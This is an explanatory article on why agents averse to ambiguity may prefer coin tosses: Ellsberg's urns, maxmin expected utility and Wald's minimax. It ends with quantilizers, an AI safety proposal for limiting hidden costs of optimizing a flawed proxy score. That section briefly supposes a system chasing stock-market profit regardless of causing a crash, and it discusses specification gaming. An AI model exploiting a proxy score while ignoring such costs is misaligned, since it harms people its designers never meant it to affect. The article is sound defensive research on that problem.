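# Deliberate randomization under ambiguity aversion and worst-case choice

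## Ambiguity, worst-case rules and the question of the coin

Deliberate randomization is the practice of letting a chance device with known odds, such as a fair coin, make a choice because one prefers the toss to every option it could select. The standard theory of rational choice gives no reason to do this, since an agent that maximizes expected utility can't do better by tossing a coin than by picking its best option. But an agent can strictly prefer the coin if it cannot settle on one probability for the events that concern it and judges each option by how badly it could reasonably expect to do. Economists and philosophers have argued since the early 1960s about whether that preference is sensible, starting from a thought experiment with two urns.

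### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each colour. The other holds anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, and the reader does not know how many. A bet on a colour from one of the urns pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn is that colour, and nothing otherwise.

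Most people do not mind which colour they bet on if the urn stays the same. But Ellsberg reported that a majority would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one, whether the bet is on red or black. A small minority prefer the unknown urn for both colours, and some people are indifferent among all four bets.

No single probability fits the majority's pair of answers. Suppose a person thinks the chance of red from the unknown urn is r, so the chance of black is 1 − r. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so an expected-utility maximizer takes the bet she thinks is likelier to win, however cautious she is about money. If she prefers red from the known urn, r must be below 0.5. If she also prefers black from the known urn, 1 − r must be below 0.5, so r must be above 0.5, which is a contradiction. The contradiction remains even if she distrusts what the experimenter told her about the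 known urn. If she thinks its share of red is some other number s, her two preferences require both r < s and r > s.

Ellsberg meant the example as a challenge to the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a person's choices among bets always reveal a probability for each event. A companion example tests one of those axioms. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Savage's sure-thing principle is that when two options have the same outcomes outside some event, only their outcomes inside the event should decide between them. What the bets pay on yellow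 should therefore not affect either choice, and a person who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

Ellsberg found that the preference for the known urn persists after a small sample from the unknown urn (one red ball and one black, say), and that many people still bet on red from the known urn when only 49 of its 100 balls are red. Several of the people he questioned, including Savage, kept their answers after considering the conflict with the axioms.

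These were informal questions about hypothetical bets, though, and later laboratory results are more mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as robust among many experimental subjects but by no means universal, and cites experiments that found it less often than people usually suppose. The entry also reports a deflationary reading, on which people carry over a sensible suspicion from ordinary life that whoever offers a bet on an unknown urn may have rigged it. What follows depends less on how common the preference is than on whether a reasonable agent could hold it.

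### Why a coin cannot help an expected-utility maximizer

An *act* is an option described by the payoff it gives in each possible state of the world. A bet on red is an act with two relevant states: it pays the prize if the ball is red and nothing if the ball is black. For an agent with a probability p(s) for each state s and a utility u for each payoff, the expected utility of an act f is

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

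with the sum running over all the states.

*Mixing*, or randomizing, means letting a device with known probabilities select among acts. Suppose the device selects f with probability α and g with probability 1 − α. In each state s the agent then faces a small lottery with known odds, worth α · u(f(s)) + (1 − α) · u(g(s)). Multiply each of these values by the probability of its state, add them up, and the terms regroup:

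EU(mixture) = α · EU(f) + (1 − α) · EU(g).

Under expected utility, a mixture is worth the weighted average of its parts, so it is never worth more than the best of them. If a bet on red is worth 0.6 and a bet on black 0.4, a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.5, which is 0.1 less than betting on red. If the two bets are worth the same, the toss makes no difference. The same holds for any number of acts and any odds. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, conclude that agents who follow expected utility should never strictly prefer to randomize. In a one-off choice, such an agent has no use for a coin except to break a tie.

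The regrouping works because the agent uses the same p to evaluate f, g and the mixture, and it fails when the agent has no single p.

### Many priors, and the worst of them

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty for which the agent has no single probability. It differs from risk, where the odds are known, as with a roulette wheel or the urn with 50 balls of each colour. Ellsberg held that ambiguity depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of a person's information. He treated it as a matter of degree, and thought that the results of research and development or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent were likely to be more ambiguous than anything that depends on a coin toss.

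A common way to represent ambiguity is with a *set of priors*, all the probability distributions over states that the agent treats as possible. *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. For Ellsberg's unknown urn, the set might contain every chance of red from 0 to 1. Someone who had seen a sample, or knew something about how experimenters fill urns, would have a narrower set.

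Each act now has a range of expected utilities, and the agent still needs a rule for choosing. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, supplied the axioms for one such rule. *Maxmin expected utility* (MEU) ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set of priors C:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

The number V(f) is the *worst-case value* of f, and the agent takes the act for which it is highest.

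An MEU agent ranks each bet by its lowest expected payoff across the priors, not by its lowest possible payoff. Every one of Ellsberg's bets can pay nothing, so an agent that ranked them by their lowest possible payoff would be indifferent among them all. In the three-colour urn, with a prize worth 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 under every prior, while a bet on black is worth 0 under the prior with no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 under every prior, while a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 under the prior with no yellow balls. The MEU agent therefore chooses red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as the majority do.

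Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent ranks acts in this way if and only if its preferences meet five conditions. Three are familiar from expected utility: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The fourth is a weakened form of the independence axiom. The full axiom says that mixing two acts with the same third act never reverses their order. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third act gives the same thing in every state, because a third act whose payoff varies may hedge one act, by offsetting its low payoffs, without hedging the other. The fifth condition, uncertainty aversion, says that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. The mixture can be strictly better, whereas under expected utility it would have to be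 exactly as good.

Ellsberg thought that choosing by the worst expectation alone would ignore any evidence that favours some priors over others. He proposed instead adding the expected utility under one's best estimate, weighted by one's confidence ρ in that estimate (a number between 0 and 1), to the worst expectation, weighted by 1 − ρ. He imagined a follower of Savage objecting that the best estimate already accounts for the bad possibilities, so this rule counts them twice. He had his cautious chooser give the pragmatic reply that, when she cannot judge confidently among a range of distributions, the rule leads her to acts whose expected value depends little on which one is right, while giving up little expected value by her best estimate.

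Ellsberg's blend gives the same value as MEU applied to a smaller set of priors, formed by moving every prior part of the way toward the best estimate. Much of the complaint that MEU is too pessimistic is therefore about how wide the agent's set of priors is, since a narrower set makes the rule less pessimistic. If the set includes every chance of red from 0 to 1, an MEU agent prefers a ticket with a known 1% chance of the prize to a bet on either colour from the unknown urn, a preference few people would share.

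In another reading of the rule, C is the set of distributions that might be true in a statistical problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect this reading to the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought it reasonable when the experimenter has no prior or does not know it. One can then picture an adversary who picks the most harmful distribution. Quantilizers, agents that draw at random from the higher-scoring part of a trusted distribution over actions, are optimal in a similar setting where the adversary picks hidden costs.

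### An urn with 40 to 60 red balls

An urn holds 100 red and black balls, and the agent knows only that between 40 and 60 are red. Winning the prize has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, so the expected utility of a bet is its probability of winning. The set of priors contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent may bet on red, bet on black, or take a ticket that wins the same prize with known probability 0.49.

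| Option | Value if 40 balls are red | Value if 60 balls are red | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bet on black | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ticket | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

An MEU agent that has to pick one of the three takes the ticket. An expected-utility maximizer never does, because whatever probability it gives to red, at least one colour has a probability of 0.5 or more, which beats the ticket's 0.49. Less pessimistic agents can also prefer the ticket. Under Ellsberg's blended rule, with a best estimate of 0.5, each bet is worth 0.4 + 0.1ρ, where ρ is the agent's confidence in that estimate, so the agent takes the ticket whenever ρ is below 0.9.

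The agent in this example can choose which colour to bet on, but the subjects in Ellsberg's original experiment could not. Ellsberg noted in a footnote that he had never invited people to choose urn and colour together. If he had, they could have flipped a coin to pick a colour for the unknown urn, and this might have affected their choices. Choosing the colour by a fair coin flip gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa based his reply to Ellsberg on this kind of coin flip.

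### What counts as deliberate

People's choices can look random even when they don't want to randomize. Their tastes may change from one occasion to the next, or they may have stable tastes but make mistakes. Agranov and Ortoleva distinguish both cases from an explicit desire to randomize. Someone may also try an option at random because she values the information she will gain. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, model deliberate randomization as choosing the best lottery an agent can build from the available options, according to the agent's underlying preferences. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, attributes most of the mixing that people did over lotteries with known odds to noise, and only a small part to a strict preference for mixtures.

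Two questions remain open for MEU and similar rules. The first is when the rule ranks a mixture strictly above every act in it. The second is whether an agent with such a rule is coherent, in the sense that it could endorse its preferences on reflection and carry out its plans without setting itself up for a loss. The urn with 40 to 60 red balls shows why the second question is hard. Suppose the agent turns down the ticket and tosses the coin, and the coin selects red. The agent now holds a bet on red, with a worst-case value of 0.4. If the ticket is still on offer at 0.49, the agent's rule ranks the ticket above the bet, although it ranked the toss above the ticket earlier.

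## How mixing raises the worst case

In the urn with 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on red is worth least if 40 balls are red, and a bet on black is worth least if 60 are. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin, bets on red if it lands heads and bets on black if it lands tails. If the chance of drawing a red ball is p, the agent wins with probability

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½.

The unknown p cancels out, so the toss is worth 0.5 under every prior in the set, and its worst-case value is also 0.5. Each bet alone has a worst-case value of 0.4, and the ticket is worth 0.49, so an MEU agent strictly prefers the toss to all three.

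The coin does not have to be exactly fair. If it selects red with probability α, the worst-case value of the toss is 0.6 − 0.2α for α above ½, and 0.4 + 0.2α for α below ½. This value is highest, at 0.5, when the coin is fair, and it exceeds the ticket's value whenever α is between 0.45 and 0.55.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, discuss a starker case with two actions and two states, in which each action pays 1 in a different state and 0 otherwise. Either action alone guarantees 0, while an even mixture guarantees an expected value of ½. In their account, tossing a coin hedges by replacing a probability that depends on the unknown urn with one that the agent knows. The calculation assumes what they call mixed consequentialism, meaning that the agent is indifferent between two mixtures that give the same distribution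 of outcomes in every state. Such an agent regards a coin toss between betting on red and betting on black as equivalent to a ticket that wins with probability 0.5.

### When a mixture beats its parts

Write E_p(f) for the expected utility of act f under prior p, and let m be the mixture that selects f with probability α and g with probability 1 − α, where α is strictly between 0 and 1. Then

Let m be a mixture that selects act f with probability α and act g with probability 1 − α, and let V be the lowest expected utility over the set of priors C. Then V(m) = min over p in C of [α · E_p(f) + (1 − α) · E_p(g)] ≥ α · V(f) + (1 − α) · V(g). The inequality holds because V(m) evaluates both acts under the same prior, while V(f) and V(g) may reach their minimums under different priors.

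Under any prior, f is worth at least V(f) and g is worth at least V(g), so the mixture is worth at least the weighted average of V(f) and V(g). This holds even under the prior that is worst for the mixture, so the mixture's worst-case value is at least that average.

The two sides are equal exactly when a single prior is worst for both acts. If such a prior exists, the mixture is worth the average of V(f) and V(g) under it, and can't be worth less under any other prior. Conversely, suppose the two sides are equal, and take a prior that is worst for the mixture. If f were worth more than V(f) under that prior, g would have to be worth less than V(g) to compensate, which is impossible because V(g) is the least g can be worth. So f is worth V(f) under that prior and, by the same reasoning, g is worth V(g).

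If two acts have the same worst-case value and no prior is worst for both, the agent therefore strictly prefers a mixture of them to either act alone. Bets on red and black are an example.

Two bets on the same colour do not hedge each other. Suppose one act pays 1 if the ball is red and 0 if it is black, and another pays 0.8 on red and 0.2 on black. Both are worth least when 40 balls are red, 0.40 for the first and 0.44 for the second. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth the average, 0.42, which is less than the second act alone. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, call two acts affinely related if one of them has the same utility in every state, or if the utilities of one are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Here the second act's utilities are 0.6 times the first's, plus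 0.2. MEU values a mixture of affinely related acts at exactly their average, whatever the set of priors. The ticket has the same utility in every state, so mixing it with another act never hedges.

If two acts have different worst-case values, a mixture can have a higher worst-case value than their average but a lower one than the better act. Suppose the bet on black pays a smaller prize, with a utility of 0.6. Its worst-case value is then 0.24, while red's is still 0.40. A fair coin between them has a worst-case value of 0.38, which is above the average of 0.32 but below red's 0.40. No other odds make the mixture better than red, because if 40 balls are red, the bet on red is worth 0.40 and the bet on black only 0.36, so any weight on black lowers the mixture's value under that prior.

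If the black prize is worth 0.8, the bet on black is worth 0.48 when 40 balls are red. Betting on red with probability 4/9 and on black otherwise is worth 4/9 (about 0.44) under every prior, so mixing helps again. In general, some mixture of f with g beats f if and only if g is worth more than V(f) under every prior that is worst for f. The value of g under other priors affects only how much weight g should get.

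### The axioms behind the rule

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's setting, an act gives a lottery with known odds in each state, and mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. Of their five conditions, uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence matter most for deliberate randomization. Certainty-independence is a weakened independence axiom that covers only mixtures with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state. The other three conditions, weak order, continuity and monotonicity, are also part of expected utility theory. Continuity means that if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse than g.

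In the representation theorem, the set of priors C is closed and convex. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) The utility function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Unless the agent is indifferent among all acts, C is also unique, so an observer could in principle recover it from the agent's choices.

In the proof, certainty-independence reduces to the ordinary independence axiom for constant acts, so the standard theorem on choice among lotteries gives the utility function u. Continuity and monotonicity imply that every act is exactly as good as some lottery, and the value of the act is the utility of that lottery.

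One can now treat an act as a list of utilities, one for each state. Because of certainty-independence, adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to the act's value, and multiplying every entry by a positive number multiplies the value by that number. Because of uncertainty aversion, the value of the sum of two lists is at least the sum of their values. If the lists are equally good, this holds because an even mixture of them is at least as good as either. If one is worse, Gilboa and Schmeidler add a constant to it to make the two equally good, apply the same argument, and then subtract the constant.

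A geometric argument finishes the proof. For each list, there is a probability distribution under which its expected utility equals its value and every other list's expected utility is at least that other list's value. C is the smallest closed, convex set containing these distributions, and the value of any act is its lowest expected utility over C.

Expected utility theory requires the full independence axiom, which rules out a strict preference for the coin. The agent with the 40-to-60 urn is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If the agent mixes each bet half and half with the bet on black, the red bet becomes the coin toss and the black bet is unchanged. Full independence would make these two equally good, but the MEU agent values the toss at 0.5 and the black bet at 0.4. If the agent instead mixes each bet half and half with the ticket, both mixtures are worth 0.445,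 so the agent remains indifferent, as certainty-independence requires.

Weakening independence allows an agent to either like or dislike coin tosses. The preference for mixing comes from the uncertainty aversion axiom. An optimist who ranks acts by their highest expected utility over C meets all five conditions except uncertainty aversion. This agent values each bet at 0.6 and the toss at 0.5, so it prefers either bet to the toss.

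That axiom requires only that the mixture be at least as good, so an expected-utility maximizer, whose set C contains one prior, also satisfies it. But if C contains two different priors, MEU requires the agent to strictly prefer some mixture to either of the acts in it. Some act f has different expected utilities under the two priors. Let g be the act whose utility in each state is c minus that of f, with the constant c chosen so that f and g have the same worst-case value. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected utility of c/2 in every state, which is more than the worst-case value of either act. Red and black are such a pair, with c = 1.

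Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a partly psychological reason for weakening independence. An agent that prefers f to g can picture mixtures with a constant act more easily than mixtures with an arbitrary one, so it is less likely to reverse its preference when the act mixed in is constant. This seems weak as a claim about rationality, because an agent can have good reason to keep a preference even when the mixtures are hard to picture. Their other reason, that full independence does not account for hedging, is stronger, since the urn example shows what an agent can gain by hedging.

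Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues proved a version of the theorem in which acts pay prizes directly rather than lotteries. They measure utility through chains of equal trade-offs between prizes. In their version of uncertainty aversion, if the utility of act h in every state is a weighted average of the utilities of acts f and g, with the same weights in each state, then h is at least as good as the worse of f and g. They describe this as a weak preference for smoothing utility across states, which leaves the agent less exposed to uncertainty about the states' probabilities. An agent could smooth utility without a coin, for example with a contract that pays a middling amount whichever ball is drawn. To extend the preference to coin tossing, one must also assume that the agent values the coin's lottery in each state at its expected utility.

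### A game against nature

The statistical interpretation of worst-case choice comes from Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). An experimenter knows only that the true distribution of the data belongs to some class. Each decision rule has an expected loss, or risk, under each distribution in the class. A minimax solution is a rule whose highest risk is as low as possible. Since loss is negative utility, such a rule also makes the lowest expected utility as high as possible.

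For a finite set of states, Battigalli and colleagues write Wald's rule as a ranking of mixtures by their lowest expected utility in any state. This is MEU when C contains every distribution over the states. To get this rule, they add an axiom of extreme caution, under which the agent strictly prefers a lottery with known odds to any mixture that does worse than it in even one state. How low the rule values a bet depends on how one describes the states. If the states are the colours that might come up, a bet on either colour is worth 0 and the toss is worth 0.5. If they are the possible contents of the urn, from 40 to 60 red balls, each bet is worth 0.4 as before.

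Wald interpreted such a problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Each player chooses a strategy without knowing the other's choice, and may choose it at random. The decision maker's opponent is a fictitious player, usually called nature. *Statistical game*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes nature's mixed strategy as a probability measure over what the statistician does not know, and the statistician's as a randomized decision rule. For an MEU agent, nature picks a prior from C and the agent picks a mixture of acts.

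Suppose the agent has to announce its mixture, and nature then picks the prior that is worst for it. The most the agent can secure is the maximum over mixtures of their worst-case values. Now suppose nature has to announce the prior, and the agent then picks its best act. Nature can hold the agent down to the minimum over priors of the best act's expected utility. The agent can't do worse by moving second, so the second number is at least as large as the first. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which they are equal:

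max over m of [min over p in C of E_p(m)] = min over p in C of [max over f of E_p(f)].

On the right, f ranges over single acts, because mixing can't improve on the best act once the prior is known.

*Minimax Procedures* (Kempthorne, 2016) states von Neumann's version of the theorem, for finitely many states and decision procedures. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) treats an agent who has a set of priors and faces an opponent called a bookie. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a closed set of priors, and an agent that can randomize. The bookie may also randomize over the priors, but if the set is convex, the bookie can do just as well with a single prior from it.

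The urn shows why it matters that the agent can mix and that the set C is convex. If the agent can't mix, the most it can guarantee is the ticket's 0.49, while the right-hand side of the equation is 0.5. If the agent can mix but knows that the urn holds exactly 40 red balls or exactly 60, C contains only two priors. The toss still guarantees 0.5, but an agent that learns which prior nature chose can win with probability 0.6. The two values become equal if nature may also toss a coin to choose between the priors, which makes the overall chance of red 0.5. Adding such averages to C never changes an act's worst-case value, because an average of expected utilities can't be lower than the lowest of them.

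### The least favourable prior

The *least favourable prior* is the one under which the agent's best expected payoff is lowest. The last row of the table gives the best expected payoff the agent could get if it knew the contents of the urn.

| Option | 40 red | 50 red | 60 red | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bet on black | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
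| Ticket | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fair coin between red and black | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best option if the agent knew the contents | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | |

The last row is lowest when 50 balls are red, so the least favourable prior gives red a probability of 0.5. Tossing the coin guarantees the agent 0.5, and no strategy gives more than 0.5 under this prior, so 0.5 is the most the agent can guarantee.

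Wald described a shortcut that often finds such solutions. The analyst guesses a prior, finds a rule that is best under it, and checks whether the rule's worst-case value equals its value under that prior. If it does, the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable. For the urn, suppose the guess is a 0.5 chance of red. The toss has a value of 0.5 both under this prior and in the worst case, so it is minimax. The bet on red is also a best choice under this prior, but it fails the check because its worst-case value is 0.4.

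An expected-utility maximizer whose only prior is 0.5 is indifferent among all mixtures of red and black, including the two pure bets. It has no reason to toss a coin, and if it bets on red it guarantees itself only 0.4. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is a best choice against a least favourable prior. This does not make the worst-case agent an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, because the toss is better than betting on red only when both are evaluated against the whole set of priors.

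A coin can help only if two or more acts tie for best under the least favourable prior, because an optimal mixture must be a best choice under that prior. With a black prize worth 0.8, red and black tie when the chance of red is 4/9, which is inside the set, so the agent mixes. With a black prize worth 0.6, they tie at 0.375, which is outside the set. The least favourable prior is then 0.4, where red is the only best act, so the agent bets on red without a coin. It would do the same in the original problem if it knew that at least 55 balls were red.

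In some worst-case problems, the agent doesn't need to randomize because an intermediate action is available. Kempthorne gives the example of estimating an unknown chance of success θ from S successes in n trials, under squared-error loss. The minimax estimate is (S + √n/2)/(n + √n), which pulls the observed proportion toward ½. It is the best reply to a prior concentrated around ½, and its expected loss is the same for every θ. Tossing a coin to choose between two estimates would be worse than reporting their average, because squared error grows disproportionately with the size of the miss.

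The same example shows that the guarantee can mean a higher expected loss for some values of θ. With 100 trials, the minimax estimate has an expected loss of about 0.0021 whatever θ is. The plain proportion S/n has an expected loss of 0.0025 if θ is ½, but only 0.0009 if θ is 0.1. Kempthorne notes that as the number of trials grows, the minimax estimate ends up doing worse than the plain proportion for every θ except ½. The toss in the urn example has a similar drawback, because an agent who would otherwise have bet on red gives up a 0.6 chance of winning if 60 balls are red.

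### What the game assumes about nature

The agent does not have to believe that nature is hostile. Battigalli and colleagues, following a textbook by Luce and Raiffa, treat nature's payoff in the game as purely formal. Grünwald and Halpern likewise say that most agents, such as robots and statisticians, do not face a bookie who wants them to suffer. These agents know only that the true distribution is in some set, and they decide to prepare for the worst.

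The agent has to assume that the true distribution is in C, but the toss between red and black keeps its value even if this assumption is wrong. If the urn could in fact hold as few as 30 red balls, the worst-case value of a bet on red would fall to 0.3, but the toss would still be worth 0.5. Other optimal choices lack this protection. The agent with a black prize worth 0.6 bets on red because it thinks this guarantees 0.4, but with such an urn it would guarantee only 0.3.

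The agent must also assume that nature's choice does not depend on how the coin lands. Nature may know the coin's odds. Kempthorne describes a version of the game in which nature picks its prior after learning the statistician's rule, and this knowledge is useless against a fair coin. But if an opponent could see the toss before filling the urn, it would put in 40 red balls when the coin picked red and 60 when it picked black, and the toss would be worth 0.4. If the urn is already filled, the coin and the urn only need to be independent. Whether a coin tossed after the draw would hedge as well as one tossed before it is a separate question.

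Grünwald and Halpern suggest that the equilibrium of the game can be seen as justifying the minimax rule. This is convincing when a real opponent can predict the agent's strategy, because the opponent would respond to any bias toward red by choosing an urn with 40 red balls. But if the urn was filled without regard to the agent's strategy, favoring red does no worse than the fair coin whenever the urn holds 50 or more red balls. The only argument left for the fair coin is that its expectation is 0.5 whichever prior is correct, and the game gives an agent no reason to care about its worst expectation if it doesn't already.

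## Quantilization as the best reply to an adversary who picks hidden costs

Quantilizers solve a problem like the urn problem, except that nature picks the hidden costs of the agent's own actions instead of the contents of an urn. The idea comes from AI safety, where designers often have to direct a system with a score that leaves out some of what they care about. *New paper*, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of a workshop paper by its research fellow Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, lists posts by Taylor on the subject from September 2015 and January 2016, and calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

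The designer scores each action a with a *proxy utility* U(a), which may leave out some costs. The designer also has a *base distribution* D over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The designer doesn't know which actions have hidden costs, but assumes that actions drawn from D have little hidden cost on average.

A *quantilizer* draws an action at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution D, ranked by proxy utility (the best-scoring tenth if q = 0.1). At q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions with some probability under D. MIRI presents this as a precise form of satisficing, or accepting any action that scores well enough. A satisficer could still pick the highest-scoring action, or build a maximizer to act on its behalf. A quantilizer's probability of taking any given action is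 at most 1/q times that action's probability under D, so it will rarely build a maximizer if doing so is rare under D.

### Why the best reply is a quantilizer

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a. Costs are never negative, and their average under D is at most k. The agent picks a distribution S over actions, and an adversary who knows S then picks the costs. The worst-case value of S is

V(S) = min over c of Σ S(a) · [U(a) − c(a)].

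Consider the adversary's choice first. Each unit of cost on action a uses up D(a) of the budget k and takes S(a) from the agent's expected utility. The adversary therefore does the most damage per unit of budget where the ratio S(a)/D(a) is highest, and does best by putting the whole budget on one such action, at a cost of k/D(a). This gives

V(S) = Σ S(a) · U(a) − k · max over a of S(a)/D(a).

If S gives any probability to an action that D never takes, the adversary can do unlimited damage, because costs on that action use none of the budget.

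Now suppose the agent lets the highest ratio be 1/q. No action can then have a probability above D(a)/q. To get the most proxy utility under this cap, the agent fills the best-scoring action up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. The actions it has filled have a total probability of q under D, so S is exactly the q-quantilizer. (If the last action doesn't fit completely, it gets whatever probability remains.)

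Taylor's version has no budget k. It requires that the agent's expected cost be at most 1/q times that of D for every non-negative cost function. This amounts to the same cap on probabilities, because a strategy that took some action more than 1/q times as often as D does would violate the condition for a cost function that is positive only at that action. MIRI reports that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of D and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most 100 times, and that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with such a bound.

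The remaining step is to choose q. The guarantee is the average proxy utility of the top fraction q, minus k/q. A smaller q raises the average, but it also raises k/q because the adversary can concentrate the hidden costs on fewer options.

### Ten actions

Suppose there are ten actions, each with probability 0.1 under D, with proxy utilities from 1 to 10, and let k = 0.5. The adversary can then assign a total of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 units of cost.

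| Strategy | Expected proxy utility | Highest expected hidden cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Draw from the top two (q = 0.2) | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Draw from the top three (q = 0.3) | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| Draw from the top four (q = 0.4) | 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| Draw from the top five (q = 0.5) | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Imitate D (q = 1) | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Pure maximizing and pure imitation both guarantee 5, while the best quantilizer, which draws from the top three actions, guarantees 7.33. The adversary puts all 5 units of cost on action 10 if the agent maximizes. If the agent quantilizes, the adversary can do no better than put all 5 units on one of the top three actions, which the agent takes only a third of the time.

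When the agent draws from the top m actions, its guarantee is their total proxy utility minus 5, divided by m. Adding another action raises the guarantee only if that action's proxy utility is above the current guarantee. The top two actions guarantee 7, so adding action 8 raises the guarantee, to 7.33. Adding action 7 would then lower it, so the agent should stop at three actions.

No strategy guarantees more than 7.33. If the adversary moves first, it can spend its 5 units by putting costs of 2.67, 1.67 and 0.67 on actions 10, 9 and 8. Each of those actions is then worth 7.33, and every other action is worth 7 or less. Even an agent certain of these costs could not get more than 7.33, and it would be indifferent among the top three actions. The costs play the same role as the least favourable prior in the urn problem. The most the agent can guarantee equals the least to which the adversary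 can hold it, as expected from the minimax theorem. An agent that randomizes and draws action 8 may no longer want to take it, however, because that action on its own could be worth as little as 3.

The maximizer's guarantee gets worse as the number of actions grows. With 1,000 equally likely actions scored evenly from 1 to 10, the adversary could put a cost of 500 on the best one, reducing the maximizer's guarantee to −490. A draw from the top third would still guarantee about 7. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that when the actions form a continuum, any method that picks a single action has no guarantee. This includes methods that pick the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy utility and similarity to the demonstrations.

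An agent can get some of the benefit of quantilizing without ranking the whole base distribution. A comment on *Explained Simply*, a post about quantilizers, suggests drawing N actions from D and taking the best of them, which the commenter considers almost as good. This chooses any given action at most N times as often as D does, so its expected hidden cost is at most N · k. In the ten-action problem, its best guarantee is about 6.75, with N = 4.

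The guarantee depends on k, which the designer has to estimate. If the true average hidden cost under D could be as high as 1, the maximizer would guarantee 0 and the draw from the top three (q = 0.3) would guarantee 5.67. The best quantilizer for k = 1 guarantees 6, so a designer who chose q = 0.3 because they underestimated k by a factor of two would lose only 0.33. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting q from a bound on how far the proxy's errors can extend beyond familiar cases. It also concedes that randomizing makes an agent less useful.

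### Repeated choices

MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose the agent faces the ten-action problem twice, and the hidden cost can depend on the pair of actions it takes, with an average of at most 1 under D. If the agent draws from the top three each time, it can choose only 9 of the 100 possible pairs. Each of those 9 is about 11 times as likely as under D, so the expected hidden cost can reach 11.1. The expected proxy utility is 18, which leaves a guarantee of 6.9.

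The agent can do better by treating both choices as one decision and quantilizing over pairs. The best such strategy draws from the 36 pairs whose scores sum to 13 or more, and it guarantees 12.56. But this requires a designer to plan every future choice together, which is hard for a system that acts many times.

Separate draws guarantee 14.67, twice the single-round figure, if the total cost is the sum of a cost for each action and averages 0.5 per round under D. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes a similar assumption. It replaces the general hidden cost with an unknown penalty in the reward at each step, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for decision problems with many steps. The assumption rules out harm that comes only from a combination of actions that are each harmless alone.

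### When hidden effects can be good

Carey generalized Taylor's setting to what he calls a robust reward problem. The agent's true performance is U(a) + I(a), where U is the proxy and I is an implicit reward the designer left out of it. The agent knows U, a distribution D of human demonstrations, and a set of candidate functions for I. Carey calls the demonstrations k-adequate if the average of I under D is at least −k. If I(a) can never be positive, −I(a) is a hidden cost and this is Taylor's problem.

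Suppose instead that a hidden benefit is possible, but never above b. The guarantee of a q-quantilizer falls to

(average proxy utility of the top fraction q) − k/q − b · (1 − q)/q.

Allowing benefits lowers the guarantee because the budget limits only the net average under D. The adversary can give benefits to actions the agent avoids to offset larger costs on actions the agent takes. In the ten-action problem with b = 1, the adversary could put a cost of 14 on action 10 and a benefit of 1 on each of the others, and the average under D would still be −0.5. The best guarantee falls from 7.33 to 6, and the agent must spread its draw over the top five or six actions to get it. Once b reaches 4, no quantilizer does better than plain imitation.

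If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating D exactly guarantees a limit on the agent's expected loss. Any other strategy takes some action more often than D does and another less often. The adversary can assign a huge loss to the first action and enough benefit to the second to keep the average under D unchanged, which makes the agent's expected loss arbitrarily large.

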